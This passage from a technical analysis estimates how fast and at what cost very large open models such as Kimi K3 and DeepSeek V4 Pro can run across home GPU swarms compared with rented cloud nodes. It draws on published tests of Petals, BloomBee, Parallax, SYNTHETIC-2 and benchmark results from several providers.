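The delay from slow links raises the number of sessions needed to keep the nineteen cards busy from 19 to 114, and each session needs its own cache. LMSYS reports that K3's cache takes about 27 KB per token, which confirms the width assumed earlier. Each session also takes a fixed 54 MB on each of eight chips, or about 430 MB in total. A session with 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 3.2 GB, and 114 sessions need 365 GB. The cards have at most 264 GB free after loading the weights, which is enough for about 80 sessions, so they would be idle more than a quarter of the time.

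Gaming cards would be idle much more. If one layer takes about a millisecond, the chain needs about 2,400 sessions to stay busy, and their caches would take up 7.7 TB of memory. The 93 cards have only 1.4 TB free, so they would work less than a fifth of the time.

Running extra sessions can hide delay, but it can't make up for a shortage of bandwidth. A 100 Mbit/s link can pass on about 870 hidden states of 14 KB per second, however many users are waiting. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of bandwidth on an older 30-billion-parameter model spread over three RTX 5090 cards. They processed 32 requests at a time, which made each transfer between cards 416 KB. Communication took 10 ms per step in a data center. With the cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, on links of 331 and 76.5 Mbit/s, it took 58 ms, or 1.4 times as long as the computing. At those bandwidths, the two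 transfers alone would take about 55 ms, so bandwidth probably mattered much more than distance.

### Long prompts

Bandwidth becomes the main problem during prefill. A 100,000-token prompt sends

$$100{,}000 \times 14 \text{ KB} \approx 1.4 \text{ GB}$$

across each boundary. At 100 Mbit/s, this takes nearly two minutes.

If each card waited for the whole prompt before sending it on, the transfers across the 18 boundaries between the nineteen cards would take 34 minutes. Software avoids this by cutting the prompt into chunks, so later cards can start on the first chunk while earlier cards process the rest. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, the transfers take a little over two minutes altogether. That is close to the minimum, since the whole prompt still has to cross every link.

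LMSYS uses the same method for K3 inside a data center, with eight stages, and 91% of the hand-off time overlaps with computing. At high load, this setup processed prompts up to 1.7 times as fast as one that split individual layers, so a pipeline can be the better choice even with fast links. Over home links, sending takes much longer than computing. A card that performs 200 trillion operations a second would need about 6 seconds to compute its share of the 100,000-token prompt, then almost two minutes to send the results.

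An agent faces this full delay only once, because the caches stay on the machines. But every file it opens adds text that must go through the pipeline. A 5,000-token file adds about 6 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. When a machine drops out, its replacement must also receive all the session's hidden states so far and rebuild the cache, which takes another two minutes for a 100,000-token session.

### Newer models send more between stages

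The 14 KB figure assumes an ordinary residual stream, the design used in most models, where each layer adds its output to a running total and only this total crosses to the next machine. DeepSeek V4 and K3 have both replaced this design. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how DeepSeek widened the path between layers and Moonshot connected layers to the outputs of earlier ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro keeps four running totals instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* confirms that this increases traffic between pipeline stages. SemiAnalysis lists a multiplier of 4 and a hidden size of 7,168, which implies 57 KB per token at every boundary between stages. In training, DeepSeek kept the added time to 6.7% of a pipeline stage, but it had data-center links.

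K3's method comes from *Attention Residuals* (2026), a report by Moonshot's Kimi Team. Each layer receives its own weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs instead of a total with equal weights. Storing every layer's output would take too much memory and communication, so the team groups layers into blocks and keeps one sum of outputs per block. About eight blocks capture most of the benefit. Tim Rots's independent re-implementation of K3 uses eight blocks of up to 12 layers each.

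A machine near the end of the chain therefore needs the original token embedding (the list of numbers that enters the first layer), seven finished block sums and the unfinished eighth. That makes nine lists of 7,168 numbers, or 129 KB, while a machine near the start needs only two lists. The average traffic across each boundary in a 93-card chain is about 77 KB per token. *Attention Residuals* describes a way to avoid sending the same sums repeatedly, but it works only when a machine holds several separate stretches of the model and can keep sums from an earlier visit. It doesn't help in a simple chain, where each token visits each machine once per pass.

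| Hand-off | Size per token | 100,000-token prompt | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with hidden size 7,168 | 14 KB | 1.4 GB | 2 minutes | 1 second |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 KB | 5.7 GB | 8 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Kimi K3, last boundaries | 129 KB | 12.9 GB | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |

For a single user waiting for the next token, the extra data adds only about 0.1 seconds to the 0.48-second trip through nineteen cards. It matters more when many users share the chain, because it cuts the capacity of the last links from 870 tokens a second to about 97. Long prompts become impractical over home broadband but remain workable between rented servers with 10 Gbit/s links.

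### Fewer trips and smaller messages

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through the large model. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in a single pass because they are already available, like the tokens of a prompt. Software keeps the guesses before the first one the large model rejects and replaces that one with the large model's own choice. With the standard checking rule, the output is as good as the large model would have produced alone.

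LMSYS trained a draft model for K3 and raised the speed for one user from 113 to about 423 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. On average, a pass produces about 2.7 tokens in ordinary chat and 5 on a set of math problems with worked examples in the prompt. In a chain of distant machines, all the tokens from one pass would incur the delays between machines only once. Counting delay alone, the nineteen cards would go from 2 to almost 6 tokens a second in chat.

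But rejected guesses cross the links too. LMSYS's software checks eight positions per pass, so each hand-off is eight times as large. With K3's attention residuals, sending the data through all nineteen cards at 100 Mbit/s would take 0.9 seconds, on top of 0.48 seconds of delay. Speculation would then lose most of its benefit in chat, cutting the average time per token only from 0.59 to 0.51 seconds. At 1 Gbit/s, it would cut that time from 0.49 to 0.21 seconds. Speculation therefore helps much more between rented servers than between homes.

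Chen and colleagues found that speculation can lower total output over the internet when many users share the links, especially when the draft model proposes a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single one. BloomBee therefore discards the least promising guesses before sending them. LMSYS similarly drops weak guesses inside the data center, where checking them wastes computing time. With 256 simultaneous requests, this raised K3's output by 68% in chat.

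Compression makes the messages smaller. BloomBee compresses hidden states losslessly, grouping similar bytes together because some repeat far more than others. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 8 bits hold a number's sign and fraction. These bits look nearly random, so even perfect compression of the other 8 would only halve the size. Rounding hidden states to 8 bits also halves it, but Chen and colleagues avoid this because occasional extreme values make hidden states hard to round accurately. Even if halved, K3's largest prompt transfer would still take almost nine minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and compression does not reduce network delay.

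Operators can also reduce the number of hops. BloomBee moves KV caches to ordinary memory when a card is full, which makes room for more layers per card. It also leaves out machines whose links would slow the chain down. Moving the caches does not shorten a chain of gaming cards running K3, because two K3 layers take 33.6 GB and each card has only 32 GB.

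## How fast have models run across the internet in tests?

By the arithmetic so far, Kimi K3 on nineteen 96 GB cards in different homes would give one user about two tokens a second. Nobody seems to have tried this, but researchers have run smaller models on fewer machines, which is enough to check part of the arithmetic.

### Petals

In 2022, BLOOM was about the largest language model that anyone could download. It is not a mixture of experts, so every token uses all 176 billion parameters, which take up 176 GB at 8 bits each. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which the Petals system split BLOOM across 14 servers with a mix of gaming and workstation cards. Private owners and university labs in Europe and North America ran the servers, on connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. One user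 got 0.83 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about ten minutes.

The alternative at the time was offloading, which keeps the parameters in one computer's ordinary memory and copies them to its graphics card for every token. Copying 176 GB over a fast internal connection takes 5.5 seconds, which limits offloading to 0.18 tokens a second at most, and in practice it reached about 0.05.

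Mixtures of experts have since reversed this result, because a processor can run the few experts each token needs where they are stored. KTransformers got about 11 tokens a second this way from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on one server. Someone who wants a single working copy and can get a server with enough memory now has little reason to join a swarm.

Borzunov and colleagues also ran Petals on networks whose delay they could set. The table shows tokens per second for each user over 100 Mbit/s links.

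| Model and machines | Round trip under 5 ms | Round trip of 100 ms | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), three T4 cards | 2.29 | 1.57 | 0.20 s |
| BLOOM, three A100 cards | 1.66 | 1.23 | 0.21 s |
| BLOOM, twelve virtual servers | 1.24 | 0.57 | 0.95 s |
| BLOOM, ten RTX 3090 cards, ten users at once | 1.05 | 0.34 | 2.0 s |

On three machines, the longer delay added a fifth of a second per token for both models, even though BLOOM is two and a half times the size of Llama 2. On twelve machines, it added almost a second. These results match the formula for adding up delays by stage. On the ten gaming cards, the delay added about twice the time of ten round trips, presumably because ten users were sharing them. Bandwidth hardly mattered for a single user. On the three A100s, going from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens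 a second.

These absolute speeds probably understate what a swarm could do today. Three A100s inside one server, with fast links between them, still ran BLOOM at only 2.46 tokens a second. Reading BLOOM's 176 GB of weights at the speed of an A100's memory takes about 0.09 seconds, which would allow about 11 tokens a second. Most of the computing time was therefore overhead that better software could reduce. Sun and colleagues also report that a better method of assigning layers and choosing machines made inference times 60 to 80% shorter than with Petals' own method.

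Neither improvement removes the delay on the links, which grows with the model's size. K3 reads about 136 GB of weights per token, somewhat less than BLOOM, so its computing time should be similar. But K3 needs nine times as much memory, so on similar cards its chain would be about nine times as long.

### Parallax and BloomBee

Parallax, a newer program for running models on scattered GPUs, is designed to keep chains short by placing each copy of a model within one region where possible and favoring the arrangement with the fewest stages. In *PARALLAX*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it to run Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s in separate data centers, with an average delay of 10 ms between machines.

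At 16 bits per parameter and under heavy load, the seven cards together completed 0.40 requests a second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system. That is 3.6 times as fast, but it is still only one reply every two and a half seconds from seven of the best gaming cards. If replies averaged 300 tokens, the total would be 120 tokens a second. Storing the model at 8 bits made little difference, with a best result of 0.43 requests a second. The conditions were also favorable, because the machines were in data centers, which have steadier connections than homes.

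BloomBee's tests included real long-distance links. Chen and colleagues also measured transfer times with Petals to show the problem BloomBee is meant to solve. Transfers took 56.6% of inference time in the three-state run mentioned earlier, compared with 17.8% in a data center.

BloomBee itself then ran on an A100 in California and gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada, linked at 280 to 643 Mbit/s. It generated 108 tokens a second with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model across 32 simultaneous requests, or about 3.4 per request, which is somewhat slower than most people read. Petals generated 89 tokens a second on the same machines.

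Chen and colleagues also simulated slower links inside a single cluster. At 20 Mbit/s, BloomBee produced 67 tokens a second in total, or 2.1 per request, which was 1.76 times as fast as Petals. They appear to have limited only the bandwidth, so machines that were actually far apart would have been slower.

The runs on faster links suggest that the internet was not the only bottleneck. Without its special optimizations, BloomBee produced 104 tokens a second at 45 Gbit/s, 102 at 500 Mbit/s and 95 at 250 Mbit/s. A chain of three well-connected machines therefore loses little total output to limited bandwidth. But K3 on single cards would need a much longer chain than any of these tests used.

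### The largest model

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and develops software for decentralized AI, organized the most ambitious public run. It asked volunteers and renters to contribute GPUs to produce a dataset of worked solutions to math, coding and other problems. The launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), describes splitting large models into stages so that even an RTX 4090 can hold a stage. The strongest model in the run was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters.

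Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports four million samples and 1,253 GPUs, 736 of them in servers with eight H100s or H200s each. The company describes running DeepSeek-R1 either on one server with eight H200s or on two servers with eight 80 GB cards each, joined as a two-stage pipeline. The sample configuration it published allows only the single H200 server. The release does not show DeepSeek-R1 running on a chain of gaming cards.

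The gaming cards could still contribute by running smaller models. Prime Intellect used three models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to estimate how hard each problem was. It considered one machine with four RTX 3090s enough for an earlier project with a 32-billion-parameter model. Such a machine holds the whole model, so it can process each token without sending data over the internet.

DeepSeek-R1 may therefore be the largest model that anyone has split across the internet, but Prime Intellect doesn't report the model's speed or the distance between the paired servers. BLOOM is still the largest model with a measured speed. No one seems to have published a test of a trillion-parameter model over the public internet, though someone may have run one privately, since the programs are free to download.

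A desktop cluster can run a very large model because its owner connects the computers by cable in one room instead of over the internet, so its speed doesn't show what a swarm could do. A message between the computers typically takes well under a millisecond. If V4 Pro ran on two 512 GB Mac Studios, two hand-offs of half a millisecond each would add only one millisecond per token.

### Long prompts and many users

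All the tests that measured speed used texts that were short by the standards of an AI agent, whose sessions can easily reach 100,000 tokens. BloomBee's tests used sequences of 128 tokens, and the Petals speed tests on large models used at most 2,048. Parallax's tests used requests from ordinary chatbot conversations, and Sun and colleagues designed their method for short questions with long answers.

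Borzunov and colleagues also measured how fast Petals processes many tokens together, which gives a rough indication of its speed on long prompts. The 14-server swarm processed a single 128-token passage at 33 tokens a second and a batch of 64 such passages at 179. Even at the higher rate, a 100,000-token prompt would take more than nine minutes. A modern program might shorten that, but K3 and V4 Pro send more data per token between stages than BLOOM does.

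The tests also involved few users. Three users on the three A100s got 1.65 tokens a second each, hardly less than a single user got alone. Twelve users on the twelve virtual servers got 0.90 each, or about 11 in total, compared with 1.24 for a single user. This supports the idea that machines can work on one user's token while another's is traveling.

On slow links, total output soon stops growing much as users are added. Chen and colleagues moved part of the KV cache to ordinary memory, which let them process up to 128 requests together instead of 32. At 20 Mbit/s, total output rose by only 14%, because four times as many requests also send four times as much data over the same link. A swarm for hundreds of people would need much better connections or many separate chains, each with its own full copy of the model.

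### When machines drop out

Home computers crash, lose their connections or become unavailable when their owners want to play games. When a machine drops out, the chain loses that machine's part of every user's KV cache. Restarting the interrupted answers is practical when failures are rare, but failures are more likely in a long chain because it has more machines.

In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage, and a list of other machines that hold the same layers, ordered by delay. When a machine drops out, the user's computer picks a replacement from the list and sends it the stored data in one go. Only the replacement has to rebuild its cache.

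Borzunov and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four gaming cards inside one computer. They made hand-offs fail at random and measured tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Method | No failures | 1 in 10,000 hand-offs fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again after a failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | not finished within an hour |
| Keep no cache, recompute everything | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
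| Petals' method | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

A real swarm would probably face much lower failure rates than the highest ones in the table. A card that passes on two tokens a second and drops out once a day fails about once in 170,000 hand-offs. But recovery takes much longer in an agent session than with 1,024 tokens.

If K3 runs on 93 gaming cards and each drops out once a day on average, the chain loses a card every 15 minutes. For a session of 100,000 tokens, the user's computer would then have to send about 7.7 GB to the replacement card, which takes ten minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The session would be interrupted for much of the day.

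A swarm designed for K3 could replace cards faster by copying the caches themselves. K3's cache takes about 27 KB per token across the whole model, so even a layer with a growing cache adds only about 1.1 KB per token. If another machine kept a recent copy, replacing a card would take around ten seconds instead of ten minutes. Nobody appears to have tested this on a model of K3's size. It would also require a spare machine with the same layer already loaded, because downloading one layer takes over 20 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. With one spare per layer, the swarm would need 186 cards instead of 93.

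The swarm also has to keep every layer covered as machines come and go. Borzunov and colleagues simulated this with 206 machines, of which 100 to 110 were online at busy times and only 15 to 25 at quiet times. When machines picked their layers at random, some layer was usually missing and the swarm produced nothing. In the full version of Petals' method, machines checked every minute whether to switch to layers in short supply. This kept every layer covered throughout, and output was mostly within 10 to 15% of the best possible. The simulation used no GPUs, so it tested the assignment rule but not the time lost to loading new layers.

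Parallax also reassigns layers when machines join or leave. Tong and colleagues found that the planning takes less than 10 ms for 256 GPUs. They did not measure how long users are interrupted while machines load new weights and rebuild caches, which would take far longer.

In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI expects that neither unreliable machines nor problems of trust will ultimately prevent large training runs. These problems probably wouldn't stop a determined group with spare machines from running inference either. When machines drop out, a swarm becomes more expensive and less pleasant to use, but network delay and limited bandwidth are bigger obstacles.

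### Machines that return false results

In an open swarm, a machine can return made-up numbers, either to sabotage someone's answer or to collect payment without doing the work. One such machine is enough to spoil the whole chain's output. Borzunov and colleagues proposed two defenses but built neither. Trusted machines could send test requests that look like ordinary ones and ban any machine that answers wrongly. Users could also send the same request through two separate chains and compare the results, which doubles the computation.

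Prime Intellect built a check on the machines' work, called TOPLOC, and used it in the SYNTHETIC-2 run. Each group of machines submits a compact fingerprint of the numbers that pass between layers. Different GPUs round differently, so even correct work produces slightly different numbers, and the method therefore gives similar numbers similar fingerprints. A checking server recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. It checks the final stage first and accepts the whole group's work if that stage passes. Otherwise, it checks the stages in order until it finds the first faulty machine, which loses its reward.

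Someone could also cheat by computing every layer correctly and then choosing the wrong token at the end. Models normally pick tokens partly at random, so this kind of cheating is hard to prove. The newer version of TOPLOC makes the random numbers reproducible, so the checker can estimate which token an honest machine would have picked.

Prime Intellect reports that it wrongly penalized honest participants only 37 times in four million samples, and that checking typically took one twenty-fifth as much compute as the original inference. The company does not report how many cheats it caught or missed, so the run does not establish how well TOPLOC works against someone trying to defeat it.

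The checker presumably needs access to the whole model too. For K3, that requires a trusted server with about 1.5 TB of memory, or a slower one that loads the layers from disk in turn. An operator with the large server could run K3 on it instead.

Privacy is harder to protect than correctness. Borzunov and colleagues warn that the machines holding the first layers may be able to reconstruct a user's prompt. During a halt, the authorities enforcing it could own some of those machines. A group that rents or owns all its machines avoids both problems, but it loses the appeal of an open swarm, where strangers supply the hardware.

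### Does batch work avoid the problem?

Supporters of decentralized inference reasonably point out that much useful work does not involve a person waiting for an answer, so slow answers may be just as good as fast ones if enough of them finish in time. Chen and colleagues aim BloomBee at tasks such as processing large collections of documents, where only total output matters. Prime Intellect wants to generate training data and the trial answers that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

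Batch work does tolerate delay, but the machines have to keep every unfinished request in memory. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) works out the limit. A request gets at most one token per trip through the chain, unless the operator uses speculative decoding, so

$$\text{total tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{simultaneous requests}}{\text{stages} \times \text{delay per hop}}$$

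With two stages and 100 ms per hop, each request gets at most 5 tokens a second. Doubling the length of the chain roughly doubles the memory available for caches, and so the number of requests it can handle at once, but it also doubles the network delay. Once that delay is longer than the computing time, extra machines add almost nothing to total output.

Prime Intellect also argues that splitting a batch into smaller groups cannot increase output during decode, because the machine has to read its weights again for each group, which takes about as long as processing the whole batch at once. Chen and colleagues nevertheless gained 39.5% this way at 20 Mbit/s. The findings are compatible because Prime Intellect counted only delay, not transfer time. When bandwidth is low, a card can compute one group while it sends another, instead of waiting for the transfer to finish.

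Bandwidth sets the tighter limit for K3 in a swarm of homes. At 100 Mbit/s, all users together would get at most about 97 tokens a second. At 60 Mbit/s, which Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed, they would get at most 58. In a data center, LMSYS got more than 97 tokens a second for a single user.

Suppose each task requires an agent to read 100,000 tokens and write 20,000. All 120,000 tokens have to cross every link, so at 100 Mbit/s the nineteen 96 GB cards could finish at most 70 tasks a day. A patient group might find that worthwhile, but each agent would need more than three hours just to write its 20,000 tokens.

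The swarm is also expensive for what it delivers. Chen and colleagues assume a rental price of $0.56 per GPU-hour, at which their cheapest setup at 20 Mbit/s costs about $6.60 per million tokens for an old model with 30 billion parameters. Yuan and Long estimated $0.26 per million tokens for the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on a 96-GPU cluster.

Batch work is much more promising between whole servers, as in Prime Intellect's two-server setup for DeepSeek-R1. Four H100 nodes with 10 Gbit/s links could pass on up to 9,700 K3 tokens a second, a hundred times as many as the home links, and each token would need only four hand-offs. When one server holds the whole model, as most of the DeepSeek-R1 servers in SYNTHETIC-2 may have done, the internet carries only the questions and the finished answers.

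## Can small clouds and rental marketplaces serve these models?

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits on one rented node with eight H200s, and Kimi K3 fits on one with eight B300s, so only text has to cross the internet. A 100,000-token prompt is about 400 KB of text, which takes 0.03 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. In a swarm, sending the prompt's hidden states takes at least two minutes per link.

A few nodes in one building work almost as well. Each chip's link to the other nodes carries about 4,000 times as much data as a 100 Mbit/s home connection, with almost no delay, so an operator can even split individual layers across two nodes.

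### Who already offers this

The neocloud Lambda publishes a guide to running V4 Pro on a server with eight B200s, a setup it tested with 32 simultaneous requests. Spheron, a GPU rental platform, calls a single node with eight H200s "the right default" for V4 Pro and advises customers to add nodes only for longer contexts or more users. This advice is fairly credible because Spheron would earn more by recommending larger setups.

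Moonshot AI's K3 is more demanding. Marketplace renters usually get one server at a time, so they would need one of the newest types. A neocloud with fast links between its nodes can also combine older servers. SGLang's deployment guide for K3 lists two nodes of H200s or four of H100s.

Several companies outside the largest clouds served K3 as soon as its weights came out in July 2026. LMSYS thanks DigitalOcean, Nebius, fal, RunPod, DeepInfra, GMI Cloud and Google Cloud for serving the model with SGLang. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists Baseten, Modal, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud as partners. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, chose Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks.

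Moonshot helped some of these companies more than others, and Umans, a small self-funded provider, had no help. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company downloaded the weights and got K3 running on the day of release, using the public versions of SGLang and vLLM. Six days later it opened the service to all its customers. A small team can therefore run the largest open model without the developer's help.

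Umans used servers from Amazon's cloud. If a halt covered the largest clouds, Umans would lose those servers and have to rent from a neocloud. Other companies on these lists may also depend on large clouds, so the number of companies serving K3 overstates how much of that service would survive.

Networks that pool hardware from many owners can also run each copy of a model on its own server, as Prime Intellect's published configuration for DeepSeek-R1 did. A network that pays its members in cryptocurrency could serve K3 the same way, but only through members who each own a large enough server or cluster, so thousands of members with one gaming card each would not help.

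### Speed for one user

The best-known speed claim for K3, that speculative decoding raises its output for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, is based on two runs that used different text. vLLM reported both figures for 16 GB300 chips with the weights stored at 4 bits. According to the commands vLLM published for its eight-chip test, the plain run used random prompts of about 8,000 tokens, while the speculative run used "low-entropy" prompts, whose continuations are easy for a draft model to guess.

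Without speculation, the content of a prompt has little effect on speed, so the comparison is fair for predictable text such as code. On that kind of text, each pass through K3 produced about 4.73 tokens. In creative writing it produced about 2.61. At the same number of passes per second, creative writing would get

$$370 \times \frac{2.61}{4.73} \approx 204 \text{ tokens per second}$$

which is 1.7 times the plain speed instead of 3.1 times.

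A small operator doesn't need 16 chips for this. With eight, vLLM measured 111 tokens a second without speculation and 331 with it. Those eight chips were part of a GB300 rack, but OpenZeka, a Turkish hardware supplier, measured 101 tokens a second without speculation and 188 with it on an ordinary server with eight B300s. The smaller gain from speculation may come from less predictable text or less well-tuned software. Even the speed without speculation is nearly fifty times what one user would get from the nineteen home computers in the earlier example.

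### Many users on one node

The next table shows K3's total output on a busy node or pair of nodes. The figures include only generated tokens, and none of the Umans runs used speculative decoding.

| Chips | Test | Sessions | Total tokens per second | Average per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B300 | OpenZeka, short prompts | 64 | about 1,700 | 27 |
| 8 × B300 | Umans, new prompts of 8,192 tokens | 16 | 552 | 35 |
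| 16 × B300 | Umans, same prompts | 64 | 1,163 | 18 |
| 16 × B200 | Umans, same prompts | 16 | 368 | 23 |
| 8 × GB300 | LMSYS, recorded coding-agent sessions | 48 | 541 | 11 |

Prompt length explains much of the spread. Umans cleared its caches before every round, so the chips processed each prompt from the beginning and had less time left to generate text. With more sessions, one B300 node reached 907 tokens a second, but each user's output slowed.

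Reading a new prompt also delays the next token for other users. On a single node, Umans saw pauses of about 22 seconds. Processing new prompts in pieces, in the same passes as other users' tokens, cut the longest pause to 1.26 seconds. With two nodes, Umans used one to read prompts and the other to generate text, and each of the 64 users got at least 32 tokens a second once their answer had started. The average in the table is lower because it includes the wait for the prompt to be read.

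Long agent sessions hit the memory limit first. In LMSYS's test, output collapsed at 16 sessions when each chip kept a full copy of the caches. Splitting the caches among the eight chips made room for 12.2 million tokens instead of 1.5 million, enough for 48 sessions.

Umans had the same problem on its pair of B200 nodes. Its first setup, which kept a separate copy of the attention layers on each node, could safely handle only two agents at once. With four or eight, the caches filled up and the work stopped. A second setup spread every session's cache across all 16 chips and had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. But speed would still have limited how many agents the pair could serve, because it never generated more than about 430 tokens a second. With 150 active agents, each would have got fewer than three tokens a second.

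Speculative decoding can slow a busy node down. With eight agents on the B200 pair, it lowered Umans' total output by 27%. With 64 users on one B300 node, OpenZeka's speed per user fell from 27 to 11 tokens a second. A small operator can therefore offer 300 tokens a second to one user or a moderate speed to dozens, but not both at once.

### Agents per node

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a continuing series of speed tests on real hardware. Its agent test, AgentX, replays recorded programming sessions. AgentX's throughput figures are easy to misread because they include input tokens, most of which are already in the chips' caches. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip, with each user receiving output at 50 tokens a second.

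The amount of new text is far smaller. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, so only about one token in 320 is newly generated. Eight B300s therefore complete

$$\frac{8 \times 6{,}083}{142{,}444} \approx 0.34 \text{ requests per second}$$

and generate about 150 tokens a second. These are rough figures, since they treat the median request as the average one.

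SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs H200* lists how many sessions ran at once:

| Output speed for each user | K3 sessions on B300s |
|---|---|
| 52 tokens per second | about 10 |
| 102 tokens per second | about 6 |
| 152 tokens per second | about 2 |

If the test used one eight-chip node, each of the ten agents made a request about every 29 seconds. Writing 444 tokens took nine of those seconds, and the rest went to reading new input and waiting for tools. This is consistent with LMSYS's 48 agents at 11 tokens a second, because an operator can serve more agents by running each one more slowly. A node with eight B300s can run roughly ten K3 agents quickly or about fifty slowly.

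V4 Pro can serve many more agents than K3. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives 71,955 tokens a second per chip at the same output speed of 50 tokens a second, about twelve times the figure for K3. At the pace of the K3 agents, eight chips could serve about 120 agents, which together generate about 1,800 tokens a second.

The models' sizes make the difference plausible. After loading the weights, a B300 node has about 1,440 GB of memory left with V4 Pro and 740 GB with K3. V4 Pro's cache also takes a sixth as much memory per token, so the node can hold nearly twelve times as many tokens of context. Generating each new token also requires reading fewer parameters with V4 Pro. Some of the advantage may come from better software, since the V4 Pro tests continued until late September and the K3 tests on this chip ended in mid-August.

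### Older and cheaper chips

The B300 is among the newest chips that small providers rent out. The B200 is from the same generation but has less memory, and test results differ on how much slower it is. In Umans' test with 16 sessions, each B300 generated three times as much text as each B200. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs B300*, the two chips have nearly equal throughput when each user gets 53 tokens a second, but the B300's is 49% higher when each user gets 98.

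Different software probably explains part of the disagreement. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reported 3,976 tokens a second per chip for the B200 when each user got 50 a second. The later comparison reported 5,834, almost 50% more on the same hardware. Umans also used new prompts every time, while AgentX takes most of its input from the cache. The SemiAnalysis comparison is more relevant to agents with long sessions, so the B200's disadvantage may be small once an operator has the two nodes that K3 needs.

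A single node of AMD's MI355X chips can also hold K3, but in the August ranking each chip processed 1,622 tokens a second, about a quarter of the B300's 6,083.

H200s are much slower than B300s. For K3, SemiAnalysis lists 70 tokens a second per H200 and almost 6,000 per B300, but this probably exaggerates the gap. The H200 entry has one session and the same throughput at every output speed, so it seems to come from a single lightly loaded run. Nvidia's recipe for running Moonshot AI's model on H200s uses 32 chips, split into four stages of eight, which suggests that a working H200 cluster needs to be larger than the minimum.

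V4 Pro is a more practical choice for these chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* gives 370 tokens a second per H200 when each user gets 13 a second, and 344 when each gets 19. Both per-user speeds are comfortable for reading but slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens per task. NVIDIA claims that a GB200 rack does 30 times as much work per watt as H200s on this model. NVIDIA has an interest in selling the newer chips, but it bases the claim on InferenceX tests. The generation of chips a small operator can get may therefore matter more than its size.

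### The cost of a small setup

A large operator can spread a model's experts over dozens of chips. Comparing 72-chip racks with ordinary servers that use the same generation of chips gives an idea of how much this helps.

In August, racks had a modest advantage over ordinary servers in running K3. At 50 tokens a second per user, a chip in a GB300 rack processed 32% more tokens than a B300 in an ordinary server. For the GB200 rack and the B200, the difference was 15%. In a later test, reported in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, the GB300 reached 11,814 tokens a second per chip at 107 a second per user, about three times the B300's 3,999 at 102. But the B300 results had hardly changed since August, so newer software on the rack probably accounts for part of the gap.

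For V4 Pro at 90 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 88,840 tokens a second per chip in the rack and 21,708 in the B300 server, a fourfold difference. Yet SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* lists the B300 at 63,313 when each user gets 80 tokens a second. Whether the higher figure comes from the slightly lower speed per user or from newer software, a small operator can avoid much of the penalty of not having a rack.

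These differences are far smaller than the roughly eightyfold cost gap in Yuan and Long's comparison. Their small node was nearly empty, while SemiAnalysis compared setups busy enough to use their chips well. Someone who runs agents around the clock can keep a node busy, but a small company often can't if its customers come and go.

Small operators also pay more for each chip. In August, SemiAnalysis put the hourly cost of a B300 at $2.26 for a very large cloud that owns it, $2.52 at neocloud prices and $3.00 at retail. By October, the retail price was $4.25. Combining that price with the threefold difference for K3 gives

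$$\frac{\$0.157 \times (4.25 / 2.26)}{\$0.054} \approx 5.5$$

where $0.157 and $0.054 are the costs per million tokens on the B300 and the GB300 rack at very large clouds' prices. Someone who rents a B300 node at retail might therefore pay five or six times as much for the same work as a large cloud with its own racks. The whole node would cost $34 an hour, or about $3.40 for each of ten K3 agents.

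Small operators can benefit from software improvements too. PyTorch reports that V4 Pro's throughput on GB300 chips rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip between April and June 2026, with each user receiving roughly 50 tokens a second. Much of the gain came from changes to SGLang, which anyone can download.

### Spare capacity and failures

If a service runs on one rented node and that node fails, every session stops and the operator has to find another node. Large operators can move users to other machines. Umans treats each group of connected nodes as a single point of failure. For a production service, it recommends four B300 nodes per group and as many groups as the promised reliability requires.

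If another server were available, restarting would take minutes rather than days. The new node would first load K3's 1.56 TB of weights, which takes about 21 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s connection or two minutes from fast local disks. It would then reread the interrupted sessions, for which the operator needs only a copy of their text stored elsewhere. Umans' B200 pair read a prompt of just over a million tokens in 151 seconds, so rereading the sessions of ten agents with 100,000 tokens each would take about two and a half minutes.

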